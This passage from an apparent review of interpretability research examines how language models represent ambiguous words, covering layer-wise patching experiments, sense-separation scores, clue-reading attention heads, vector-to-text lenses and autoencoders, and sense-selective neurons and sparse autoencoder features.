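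The swap needs the ambiguous word to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs per model. One was "The metal can holds tomato soup" and "Yes I can help you now". The pair for "will", used with Llama and Qwen, was "She will see you tomorrow morning" and "Her will is very strong indeed". Scott and colleagues swapped the vectors in both directions at every layer and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. These are the average shares for homonyms, with one figure for each direction:

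| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.95 |

The figures for the early layers may be close to what the models would give without any swap. The filter for this experiment required the two original predictions to overlap by less than 0.4, so they could already overlap somewhat. Replacing the vector before the first layer changes nothing, because the same token at the same position starts with the same vector in both sentences.

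The paper illustrates its sentence pairs with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A swap at "bank" would have no effect at any layer in this pair, because the clue comes after the word. But the paper's list of candidates doesn't include this pair. It has "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" instead, where a clue comes before "bank". According to the methods section, the swap took place at the ambiguous word, so the flawed example probably doesn't affect the results.

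The results from the late layers suggest that the researchers read the prediction at the ambiguous word. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information from "bank" to later words, so a swap after that layer could not change a prediction at the end of the sentence. If the researchers had read the prediction at the end, the overlap would have dropped in the top layers instead of approaching 1.

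If the swap and the prediction are at the same position, swapping the output of the last layer must reproduce the source prediction exactly, because only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, and both process each position separately. The overlap would be 1 even if the vector contained nothing about word senses. Scott and colleagues treat the near-complete overlap in the late layers as evidence that those vectors determine the output, but the last layer's vector determines the output at its position in any transformer.

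Their second measure, swap effectiveness, has a similar problem. It divides the KL divergence between the swapped and original predictions by the divergence between the swapped and source predictions. In GPT-2, the median rose from 0.11–0.14 in the early layers to 820–1,033 in the late layers. Since the denominator is zero when the swapped and source predictions match perfectly, the ratio can become arbitrarily large as the swap approaches the last layer.

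Swaps in lower layers are more informative because the remaining layers can still use attention to read the earlier words of the destination sentence, which could pull the prediction back toward the original. Even so, swaps in the middle layers changed about two-thirds to four-fifths of the top ten predictions to those of the source. Even the "late" group in Qwen covers 15 layers, so most of its swaps left several layers to process the new vector. By the middle layers, the word's vector evidently contains most of what the model needs for its next prediction.

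That information includes much more than the sense. After "The metal can", the model should predict a verb like "holds", and after "Yes I can" a verb like "help". The swapped vector also contains information about "metal" or "Yes", the grammar and the topic. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result reflects whatever differs between the prompts, and that a vector patched at one layer includes the results of all the layers below. Comparing the result with swaps between two sentences that use the same sense would help separate sense from everything else. If replacing the vector at "The metal can" with the one at "He opened a can" also changed most of the predictions, the original result would be weak evidence about sense.

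In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set a layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing a layer in the first half of the model removed nearly all of the cosine distance, but zeroing a late layer removed only about a tenth. In Qwen, zeroing a layer removed all of the distance up to around layer 30. In Llama, it removed 4% to 14% of the distance but at least 95% of the KL divergence.

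The researchers couldn't explain the exception, since Llama and Qwen have similar designs. The experiment also can't isolate what one layer contributes to the word's sense, because setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers have added, along with the word's embedding.

### Comparing uses that share a sense

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, included the same-sense comparison that the later study lacks. They used 100 homonyms, with ten sentences for each of two senses. GPT-4o wrote the English sentences and ChatGLM4 wrote the Chinese ones. They calculated the average angle between a word's vectors in every layer of 21 models. Their disambiguation score is roughly how many degrees closer together same-sense uses are than different-sense uses.

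The score includes a correction for the surrounding text. Sentences about money resemble each other, so even unrelated words in them may have similar vectors. The researchers measured the similarity of random words within each set of sentences and between the two sets, and subtracted the appropriate value from each side of the comparison. A topic that raises the similarity of all the words in a set should therefore add little to the score. These are the highest scores of five models:

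| Model | English: best layer | Score | Chinese: best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.57 | 6 of 12 | 1.93 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.83 | 29 of 48 | 2.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.86 | 23 of 28 | 6.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 13.99 | 10 of 28 | 6.89 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.32 | 15 of 24 | 6.79 |

For English words in Llama and Qwen, the separation between senses rose quickly and then declined. This supports part of the pattern Scott and colleagues describe, using a measure that controls for sense, unlike their distances. But the separation in Llama-3.2-3B peaked at layer 6, within the range they call early. GPT-2 XL separated senses best in its last layer, so not all left-to-right models show a late decline.

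The best layer can differ between languages even within one model. Llama-3.2-3B did best at layer 23 in Chinese and layer 6 in English, but the Chinese curve is nearly flat over the middle and upper layers, so its exact peak may not mean much. All the models scored lower in Chinese than in English, including DeBERTa-v3-large, which can use the text on both sides of a word. Ma and colleagues note that many of the models learned mostly from English text.

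Part of speech accounts for some of the separation between senses. Half of the homonyms had senses with different parts of speech, like "can" the verb and "can" the noun. The models separated these better than homonyms whose senses shared a part of speech (the paper's conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake). In English, this advantage was usually largest in an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score. A vector may distinguish a noun from a verb before it distinguishes two nouns, and an average over all homonyms hides the difference.

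In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in Llama 2 and tested whether missing context could explain it. They used sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset and classified a word as having the same sense in both sentences if the cosine similarity of its two vectors was above a threshold. They chose each layer's threshold on 638 pairs and tested it on another 1,400.

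To let a left-to-right model use the whole sentence, the researchers gave it the sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", the second "bank" comes after "river". They also tried a prompt that asks for the word's meaning "in one word", and took the vector at the final colon. These are the best results after they standardized the vectors:

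| Model and input | Position of the vector | Accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | The word | 63.6% | 11 |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | The word in the second copy | 68.1% | 8 |
| Llama 2, prompt | The final colon | 72.7% | 21 |
| BERT-large, sentence once | The word | 71.0% | 22 |

Repeating the sentence improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so missing context was part of Llama 2's disadvantage. Accuracy rose most for verbs, from 58.7% to 65.6%. In 19.2% of the verb examples, the verb was the first word of its sentence, so the model had no earlier text to use.

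Accuracy at the word still declined in the upper layers when the whole sentence came before it, so a lack of context can't explain the decline. Accuracy rose with depth at the colon and at the position just before the second copy of the word, where the model has to predict that word. Liu and colleagues concluded that lower layers of Llama 2 represent the current word's meaning and higher layers prepare the next word.

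This fits nostalgebraist's trade-off and explains why sense information might be easier to find at one position than another. The repeated sentence may exaggerate the effect, though. At the second "bank", Llama 2 can predict "of" by copying from the first half of the text, so its upper layers need little information about the word's sense. Accuracy also stayed above chance in the last layer. Jin (2026), in *RSD*, compared the word's position with the end of the text in GPT-2. However, only three of the 27 pairs for "drive", one of the words that seemed to improve later on, shared a sense.

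None of these studies trained a linear probe at each layer of a left-to-right model. The declines are in angles and cosine similarity, so they don't show how much sense information a weighted sum of the vector's numbers could still recover. Scott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training a probe next.

### Attention heads that read the clue

The layers can add a word's sense to its vector only if information from the clue reaches that vector. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looks for the attention heads that carry this information in Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with public copies from many stages of training. It examines two of the models in detail, one with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. The more attention a head gives to a token, the more that token's information contributes to the head's output.

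Rivière and Trott used pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The clue comes immediately before the ambiguous noun, which avoids the problem with "The bank of the river", where the clue comes after the noun. The dataset contains 504 such pairs, and people had rated how related the noun's meanings were in each. Rivière and Trott calculated the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors, and measured how much of the variation in the ratings the distances explained (R²). Each word also has pairs with the same sense but different clues, so a model can't get a high R² just because its vectors change whenever the text does.

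The R² was 0.15 for the 14M model, 0.52 for the 410M model and 0.60 for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. For agreement between people, it was 0.64. In the 410M model, the best layer was the last of 24. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites Scott and colleagues' findings as a warning against looking for senses in late-layer cosine distances, but for the 410M model the last layer would be the right place to look.

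Performance improved abruptly between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the 14M model was close to its final score. Two of its heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly to the clue at about the same time. By the end of training, the stronger one (head 2) directed an average of 76% of the ambiguous noun's attention to the clue.

A head could attend to the clue simply by always attending to the previous word. Rivière and Trott tested this by inserting a phrase after the clue, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14M model, head 2 then attended mainly to "of", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Neither head was a general clue detector, because largely different heads attended to the clue when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", or an earlier noun, as in "The pond was drained". In the 410M model, several heads attended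 to the clue despite the inserted phrase and for different parts of speech.

The researchers then disabled heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero. These matrices determine which words a head attends to. Without them, a head still copies information from the text but can no longer pick out the clue. For comparison, the researchers did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the 14M model, disabling the two heads, separately or together, lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling the comparison heads. As a share of the intact model's R², the extra loss was 21 percentage points. Resetting the matrices to their values from the first training step caused a larger extra loss of 0.05, or 33 points. Disabling head 1 did more damage early in training, and disabling head 2 did more later.

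The effect almost disappeared in the 410M model. Disabling its six most promising heads lowered R² by only 0.001 more on average than disabling the comparison heads, and there was no measurable effect in the best layer. The difference was clearest in the first 12 layers and was gone by the last layers.

The heads may still contribute. The 410M model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the smaller one, and several may read the same clue. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable another head, and cite a case in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling larger groups of heads would be a better test of whether the 410M model depends on them.

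Nine more versions of the 14M model, trained from different random starting weights, improved at about the same point in training. But the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others. The location of such a head in one model therefore does not reliably predict its location in another, even when the architecture and training data are the same.

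These heads may not be specific to ambiguous words. The models learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" at about the same stage of training, which suggests they were learning how adjectives and nouns combine in general. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads treat "marinated lamb" differently from "marinated pork", where the noun has no second meaning to rule out. If they don't, the heads add information about "marinated" to whatever noun follows, and the food sense of "lamb" comes from that combination.

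## Translating a vector back into words

The logit lens turns a vector into words by treating every layer as if it were the last. Newer tools turn intermediate vectors into a list of tokens, a written description or a sample text. The studies that introduced these tools don't seem to have tested them on ambiguous words. We therefore have to use the tools' design and the most closely related experiments to judge whether they can distinguish two senses of a word.

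### The Jacobian lens

A middle layer may hold information in a form that the unembedding can't read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by estimating what the later layers usually do with a vector. Their Jacobian lens involves three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change in each number of a vector would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. The result is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian matrix.
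2. Average these matrices over many positions and 1,000 texts to get a single matrix *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply a new vector *h* from that layer by *J*, apply the model's usual normalization and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

In symbols, with W_U as the unembedding matrix,

lens(*h*) = softmax(W_U norm(*Jh*)).

The logit lens is the same formula without *J*. Averaging matters because a matrix from one text would reflect how the model uses the information in that text. The average shows which tokens the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

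The logit lens couldn't distinguish the toy middle-layer vectors for "bank", (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0), because the unembedding used only the third number, the score of "opened". Suppose increasing the second number by 1 in the middle layer raises the third number in the final layer by 0.5, on average over many texts. Ignoring normalization, the Jacobian lens then gives "opened" a score of 1.5 for the financial use and −1.5 for the river use.

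Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the lens finds directions that the model uses. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each vector contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. This changed the answer to "6". Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

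Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8". This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the "8" direction.

### The closest tests of ambiguity

In the experiment closest to a test of homonyms, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a word's embedding with a weighted average of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". This is a reasonable imitation of a homonym if an ambiguous word's vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, as Arora and colleagues found for context-free embeddings.

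In the lower layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the researchers changed the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even with the most ambiguous blend, the vectors in individual sentences were mostly near one country or the other.

A model might process a real homonym differently, because the word appeared many times in its training data. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "May" without context stayed out of place on the circle of months at every layer. The country sentences also contain few clues that favor one country over the other, whereas experiments on word senses depend on such clues.

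Another experiment shows that the lens can miss a distinction that the vector contains. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a text had a different property, for instance that a noun was a verb or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. The name of the imagined property rose in the lens's ranking, but the output of a probe for the property itself, with its lens directions removed, barely changed. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the lens's ranking. A vector could likewise distinguish the noun "can" from the verb "can" without "noun" or "verb" appearing in the lens.

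The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the Claude models' layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the senses of English homonyms were most clearly separated at layer 6 of 28. If the lens is just as noisy in Llama's early layers, it would miss the layers where the senses are most clearly separated.

### One direction per token

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, so the Jacobian lens has one direction per token at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's rank for a given vector therefore depends on the dot product of that vector with the token's direction. The lens has no separate direction for "bank" in the sense of a financial institution. If the "bank" direction is (1, 0) in the two-number toy stream, the loan vector (4, 3) and the river vector (4, −3) both score 4. Only the scores of other tokens, such as "loan" and "river", can reveal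 the sense. The logit lens has the same limit because it also has one direction per token.

Here is an invented example of what the lens might list for "May" in a left-to-right model:

| Text up to the word | Highest-scoring tokens (invented) |
|---|---|
| "The exam is in May" | "May", "June", "April", "spring" |
| "She politely asked: May" | "May", "might", "can", "request" |

"May" comes first in both lists, and a reader infers the month from "June" and the verb from "might". This inference can be wrong, because the list mixes what the word means with what the model could be about to produce. The lens also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. If a text says that a bank beside a river approved a loan, "river" and "loan" could both appear in the list with "bank".

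The lens could still help to test the direction claim. Subtracting the "might" direction from the "June" direction gives a candidate direction for the contrast between month and verb, without any sense labels. A researcher could then score labelled sentences along it. The scores might separate the senses poorly even if the model separates them well, because the lens directions for months seem to capture only part of how the model handles them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 cases. Equivalent swaps for months and animals worked in only 34 of 96 cases.

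One of their extensions could avoid the limit of one direction per token. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all words and adjusted for the covariance of the vectors' components. They made one direction per word, but separate passages for the money and river senses of "bank" would give it two. This would require sense labels again, however, and would be similar to the centroid method that researchers used on BERT.

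### Free descriptions

A written description of a vector can name a word's sense directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from those paragraphs alone.

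Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each vector. The verbalizer then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller squared error but does not require them to be true.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

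The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the mean vector and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares vectors rather than claims, so a good score doesn't show that a description is true.

Word senses illustrate the problem. In the earlier example, a word's sense contributed a part of length 1 to its vector, and the rest of the sentence contributed a part of length 3. If the two senses are equally common, the variance is 1 + 9 = 10. A reconstruction that reverses the sense but gets everything else right has a squared error of 2² = 4, so it scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, which is within the range of the real systems.

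The descriptions contain some false claims. One description, generated for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several positions. A theme is often enough to identify a word's sense. For example, a description about rivers settles the meaning of "bank" even if the river's name is wrong. But if the clue comes after the word, as in "The bank of the river", the verbalizer might produce a fluent description about money.

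Claims about the text are easier to check than claims about what the model is computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The post calls this "implausible" rather than false, because nobody can rule out that the model's computation involves dogs.

Another concern is that the verbalizer may infer the sense itself. A vector at "bank" could contain information about the word "muddy" from earlier in the sentence. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could use that information to infer that "bank" means a riverside, even if the original model had not.

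*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar objection, known as text inversion, that a describer may simply rewrite the text around the vector. The test used models each trained to conceal one word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The input text was the same for all three words, yet the descriptions included a model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Rewriting the text can't explain that difference. This result doesn't settle the question for word senses, though, because the text normally contains the clue to a word's sense.

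*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B identified attributes of writers, such as their native language, more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own vectors than from the writers' text. The vectors may contain conclusions that the model doesn't report when asked, or the verbalizer, which wrote the descriptions, may have drawn some of those conclusions itself.

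Editing a description can provide stronger evidence. In a couplet about grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the vector at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added a scaled-up difference between them to the residual stream. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Changing "river" to "loan" in a description of "bank" would be a similar test for word senses.

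### Text that activates a direction

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train a model to write examples instead of descriptions. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B receives a direction and writes a short text. The original model processes this text, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any of the text's vectors at layer 42. Reinforcement learning trains the copy to write texts that score higher. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it, which is not possible for a claim in a written description.

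The researchers compared this generator with three other methods, including a search for the most strongly activating passages in 10 million tokens of web text. In the first test, they built directions for 334 concepts using difference of means, and a judge model used each method's output to pick the right concept from ten candidates. In the other two tests, the vector came from a text that implied a concept without naming it, and the output had to contain the missing word. One text implied "war" by describing letters that stopped coming after a telegram.

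| Method | Concept behind a direction | Concept implied by a passage | Missing step in a factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 95.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 85.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of web text | 61.4% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The generator and the autoencoder identified directions about equally well. The autoencoder did better on implied concepts, although its descriptions were about four times as long and so had more chances to include the right word. Context also implies the sense of an ambiguous word without naming it, so the two right-hand columns are probably the better guide to how these tools would perform on word senses. Choosing among ten concepts is much easier than separating two senses of one word, unless both senses are among the candidates.

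De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried 512 features from a sparse autoencoder. With eight attempts per feature, the generator activated 89% of them, but 6.5% remained inactive after 64 attempts. It failed more often on rare features and on those related to position, such as lists and tables. The researchers suggest that some directions don't contain enough information to determine the context where the feature is active. If so, other tools that work from a single direction would struggle with the same features.

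The generated examples were also less varied than passages from the web. Descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the real text that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web passages. This lack of variety could be misleading for word senses. A feature that is active for both senses of "bank" might produce eight texts about money, all of which would pass the check because they activate the feature. Only sentences about rivers could show whether the feature is specific to the financial sense.

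### Similar descriptions, different effects

Two features can look almost identical and still affect the model differently. In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results on two features related to "green" from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The features had similar top examples, raised the scores of similar tokens, and were active on the same token when researchers asked the model for the color of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

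The researchers found the difference between the two features by looking at which later features each one influenced. The feature that had changed the answer was connected to features for color names, including one for producing the word "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colors. When the question asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

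Anthropic then tested ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, where a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5. Using only the top examples, it scored 0.457 on average, hardly better than guessing. Adding the output tokens and the connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small, but it suggests that the usual descriptions don't predict a feature's effect well.

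The two GPT-2 features labelled as dates in May could be a similar case. Their shared label doesn't show whether each feature helps the model answer questions about dates or spell "Mayflower".

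## Neurons and features that respond to the word but not its meaning

A feature that activates on every capitalized "May" responds to the word's form rather than its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the apparent polysemanticity of MLP neurons comes from shared word forms rather than from superposition.

### Comparing shared words with shared meanings

They used 407 words from SemCor (156 nouns and 251 verbs), each with two very different WordNet senses and at least five sentences per sense. They left out 31 very common verbs, such as "have" and "make", because many of their listed senses reflect grammar rather than meaning. They then compared a model's neuron activations at the word in four kinds of sentence pair:

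| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

Each word had about 100 pairs of each kind except synonym pairs. Only 251 words had a suitable synonym in SemCor, and each of those had about 50 synonym pairs. The nine models ranged from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion.

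The researchers summarize the results with a ratio called R_lex, the share of the overlap that comes from the word form. A simple version of it uses three average cosine similarities:

R = (different senses − unrelated words) / (same sense − unrelated words)

Suppose two uses of "bank" have an average similarity of 0.70 when they share a sense and 0.55 when they don't, and unrelated words average 0.20. The ratio is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 0.70, so 70% of the extra similarity between two uses of "bank" remains when the sense changes. The ratio would be 1 if the sense made no difference, and 0 if the two senses were as far apart as unrelated words. The main version of R_lex also uses the synonym pairs, and it falls below zero if a shared meaning produces more overlap than a shared word form. Both versions change similarly across the layers.

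### Overlap from the word form

In SemCor, two senses of the same word overlapped more than two synonyms did, in all nine models. The word form's share was largest in the first layer and then mostly declined, though not steadily:

| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
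| Pythia 12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A high ratio in the first layer is expected, because both senses of a word start from the same embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLPs in left-to-right models amplify the word form further, since the first layer's ratio is higher than the ratio for the embeddings alone. In GPT-2, however, the ratio rises only from 0.71 to 0.74 and then drops to 0.63 in the next layer, so the layers mostly reduce the influence of the word form.

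Some of the remaining overlap in left-to-right models probably comes from sentences in which the clue follows the word. BERT and ELECTRA, which can use such clues, reach lower ratios than GPT-2. But Llama 2 13B reaches a ratio almost as low as BERT's without using later clues, so missing context can't fully explain GPT-2's higher ratio.

The comparison with synonyms is also not quite fair, because two uses of "bank" share their word form exactly, while synonyms share a meaning only approximately and tend to appear in different phrases. This may explain why GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to only 0.57 on CoarseWSD-20, even though that dataset's senses are easy to tell apart. The final value is almost twice that on SemCor, although the researchers describe the two patterns as closely matching. In a few late layers, synonyms were about as dissimilar as unrelated words, possibly because some of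 the synonym sentences didn't have the intended meaning.

All four similarities, including the one between unrelated words, were high in the early layers, fell to their lowest in the middle and partly recovered at the end. Like the results for the reordered sentences, this suggests that the late convergence Scott and colleagues found between homonyms isn't specific to ambiguous words.

### From neurons to the residual stream

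R_lex describes the activations of MLP neurons, which can overlap heavily even when the residual stream separates two senses clearly. In the toy stream, "bank" had the vectors (4, 3) for loans and (4, −3) for rivers, with a cosine similarity of 0.28. Suppose three neurons read the first number, one reads the second, and negative inputs give an activation of zero. The activations are then (4, 4, 4, 3) for loans and (4, 4, 4, 0) for rivers, with a similarity of 0.92. The similarity between activations therefore depends on how many neurons read each kind of information, as well as on the information itself.

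Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order of the four comparisons in the outputs of the attention heads. The residual stream includes those outputs and the original embedding, so the representations of two senses probably have much in common there too. But the ratio of 0.29 for GPT-2's last MLP doesn't mean that the word form accounts for 29% of any quantity in the residual stream.

Much of the word-form overlap in the neurons lies in a few directions. Removing 20 of them from GPT-2's 3,072-number activation vectors lowered the average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 made synonyms more similar to each other than two senses of one word are.

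Their account of this result seems to contain an error. They write that removing 20 directions made different senses slightly more similar (by 0.019) and synonyms less similar (by 0.054). Those changes would widen the gap from 0.119 to 0.192, but they report that it shrank to 0.047. Reversing both signs gives almost exactly the reported gap. Different senses would then have become less similar and synonyms more similar, as one would expect after removing information about the word form.

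### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

To find neurons that do respond to meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a sense selectivity index for each neuron and word:

index = |average for sense A − average for sense B| / standard deviation within the senses

A neuron that averages 3 on "bank" as a lender and 1 on "bank" as a riverside, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has an index of 2.5. The researchers call neurons with an index above 2 sense-selective and those with an index below 0.5 sense-blind. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

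This share depends heavily on the threshold. The conventional threshold for a large effect is 0.8, but the researchers use 2 and describe it as conventional. A neuron with an index of 1.5 responds quite differently to the two senses but doesn't count as selective. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubled the number of selective neurons.

Chance, however, can make a neuron that ignores the sense look selective. If such a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, it has roughly a 0.03% chance of an index above 2 with ten sentences per sense, which is about the average in this study. With five sentences per sense, the chance is about 1.3%, which is more than the share of selective neurons in any layer of GPT-2. Many of the selective neurons for words with few sentences may therefore be flukes.

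The probes of sense-blind neurons gave conflicting results, with an accuracy of 42% in one and about 84% in another. A probe choosing between two senses can score below 50%, worse than guessing, if the test sentences helped decide which neurons count as blind. Suppose a neuron has the same average activation for both senses. If a researcher sets one sentence aside and recalculates the averages, the average for that sentence's sense moves away from the sentence's own activation, while the other average doesn't change. The sentence is now closer to the average for the wrong sense, and this happens with every sentence.

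That probe's 84% accuracy is easier to explain if the probe combined many neurons. A hundred independent neurons with an index of 0.2 each would together separate the senses as well as a single neuron with an index of 2 (0.2 × √100), which is enough for 84% accuracy. Neurons that seem not to distinguish the senses individually can therefore still carry a lot of information about the sense when combined.

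### What happens without the selective neurons

Ablation provides the best evidence that the selective neurons matter. The test was whether GPT-2 gave more probability to words that fit the sense used in a sentence, such as "loan" and "account" for the financial sense of "bank" and "river" and "shore" for the other. The intact model did so 73% of the time. Ablating the selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

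Ablating the neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank" made GPT-2 worse at predicting financial sentences but not river sentences. In a test of ten words at layer 6, ablating selective neurons was 5 to 72 times more targeted than ablating sense-blind ones. The absolute effects were small, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) changing by less than three points.

The comparison with sense-blind neurons may exaggerate the contrast, because the index doesn't require a neuron to respond to the word. A neuron whose activation is always near zero on "bank" also has an index near zero, and removing it would have little effect.

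A neuron that was active only for one sense of one word would come close to a stored sense vector, but GPT-2 has too few neurons for most of the selective ones to be that specialized. For each word, an average of 0.78% of its neurons are selective, or about 286 (24 per layer). If no two words shared any, the 407 words would need about 116,000 neurons, and GPT-2 has only 36,864. Unless most of the selective neurons are flukes, many of them must be selective for several words. The neurons for "bank" as a lender may well respond to "loan" and "cashier" too, in which case they represent money rather than a sense of "bank". Testing these neurons on those words would be a good next step.

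### Sparse autoencoder features

The same distinction applies to the features of sparse autoencoders. Here Ait Hou and Hwa did use GPT-2's residual stream. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the word's uses in at least one sense. A feature was sense-blind if it fired for both senses and had an index below 0.5. These are the averages per word for two sizes of autoencoder:

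| Layer | 32,000 features: active | Sense-blind | 128,000 features: active | Sense-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 2.9 |

Between 18% and 36% of the active features were sense-blind, and making the dictionary four times larger barely reduced that share. Ait Hou and Hwa think these features blend senses, and suggest a training penalty that would push autoencoders toward one feature per sense.

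A feature that responds to a word regardless of its sense may still describe the model accurately. A dictionary with separate, reusable directions for words and subjects should contain one for the word "bank", since representing the word is useful to the model's computation. Penalizing such features could produce an autoencoder that separates senses neatly but matches the model less well.

Some sense-blind features don't represent words. Feature 5132 was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "bank", but it was active on 47.5% of inputs. A detector for "bank" would be inactive on nearly all text, so this feature must respond to something much more general, such as grammar or position. A stricter count would include only features that respond to a word in both senses and rarely respond to other words.

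### The "John" neuron

We can also judge how many things a neuron seems to represent by the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, rather than by what triggers it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens that a vector generally makes more likely. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

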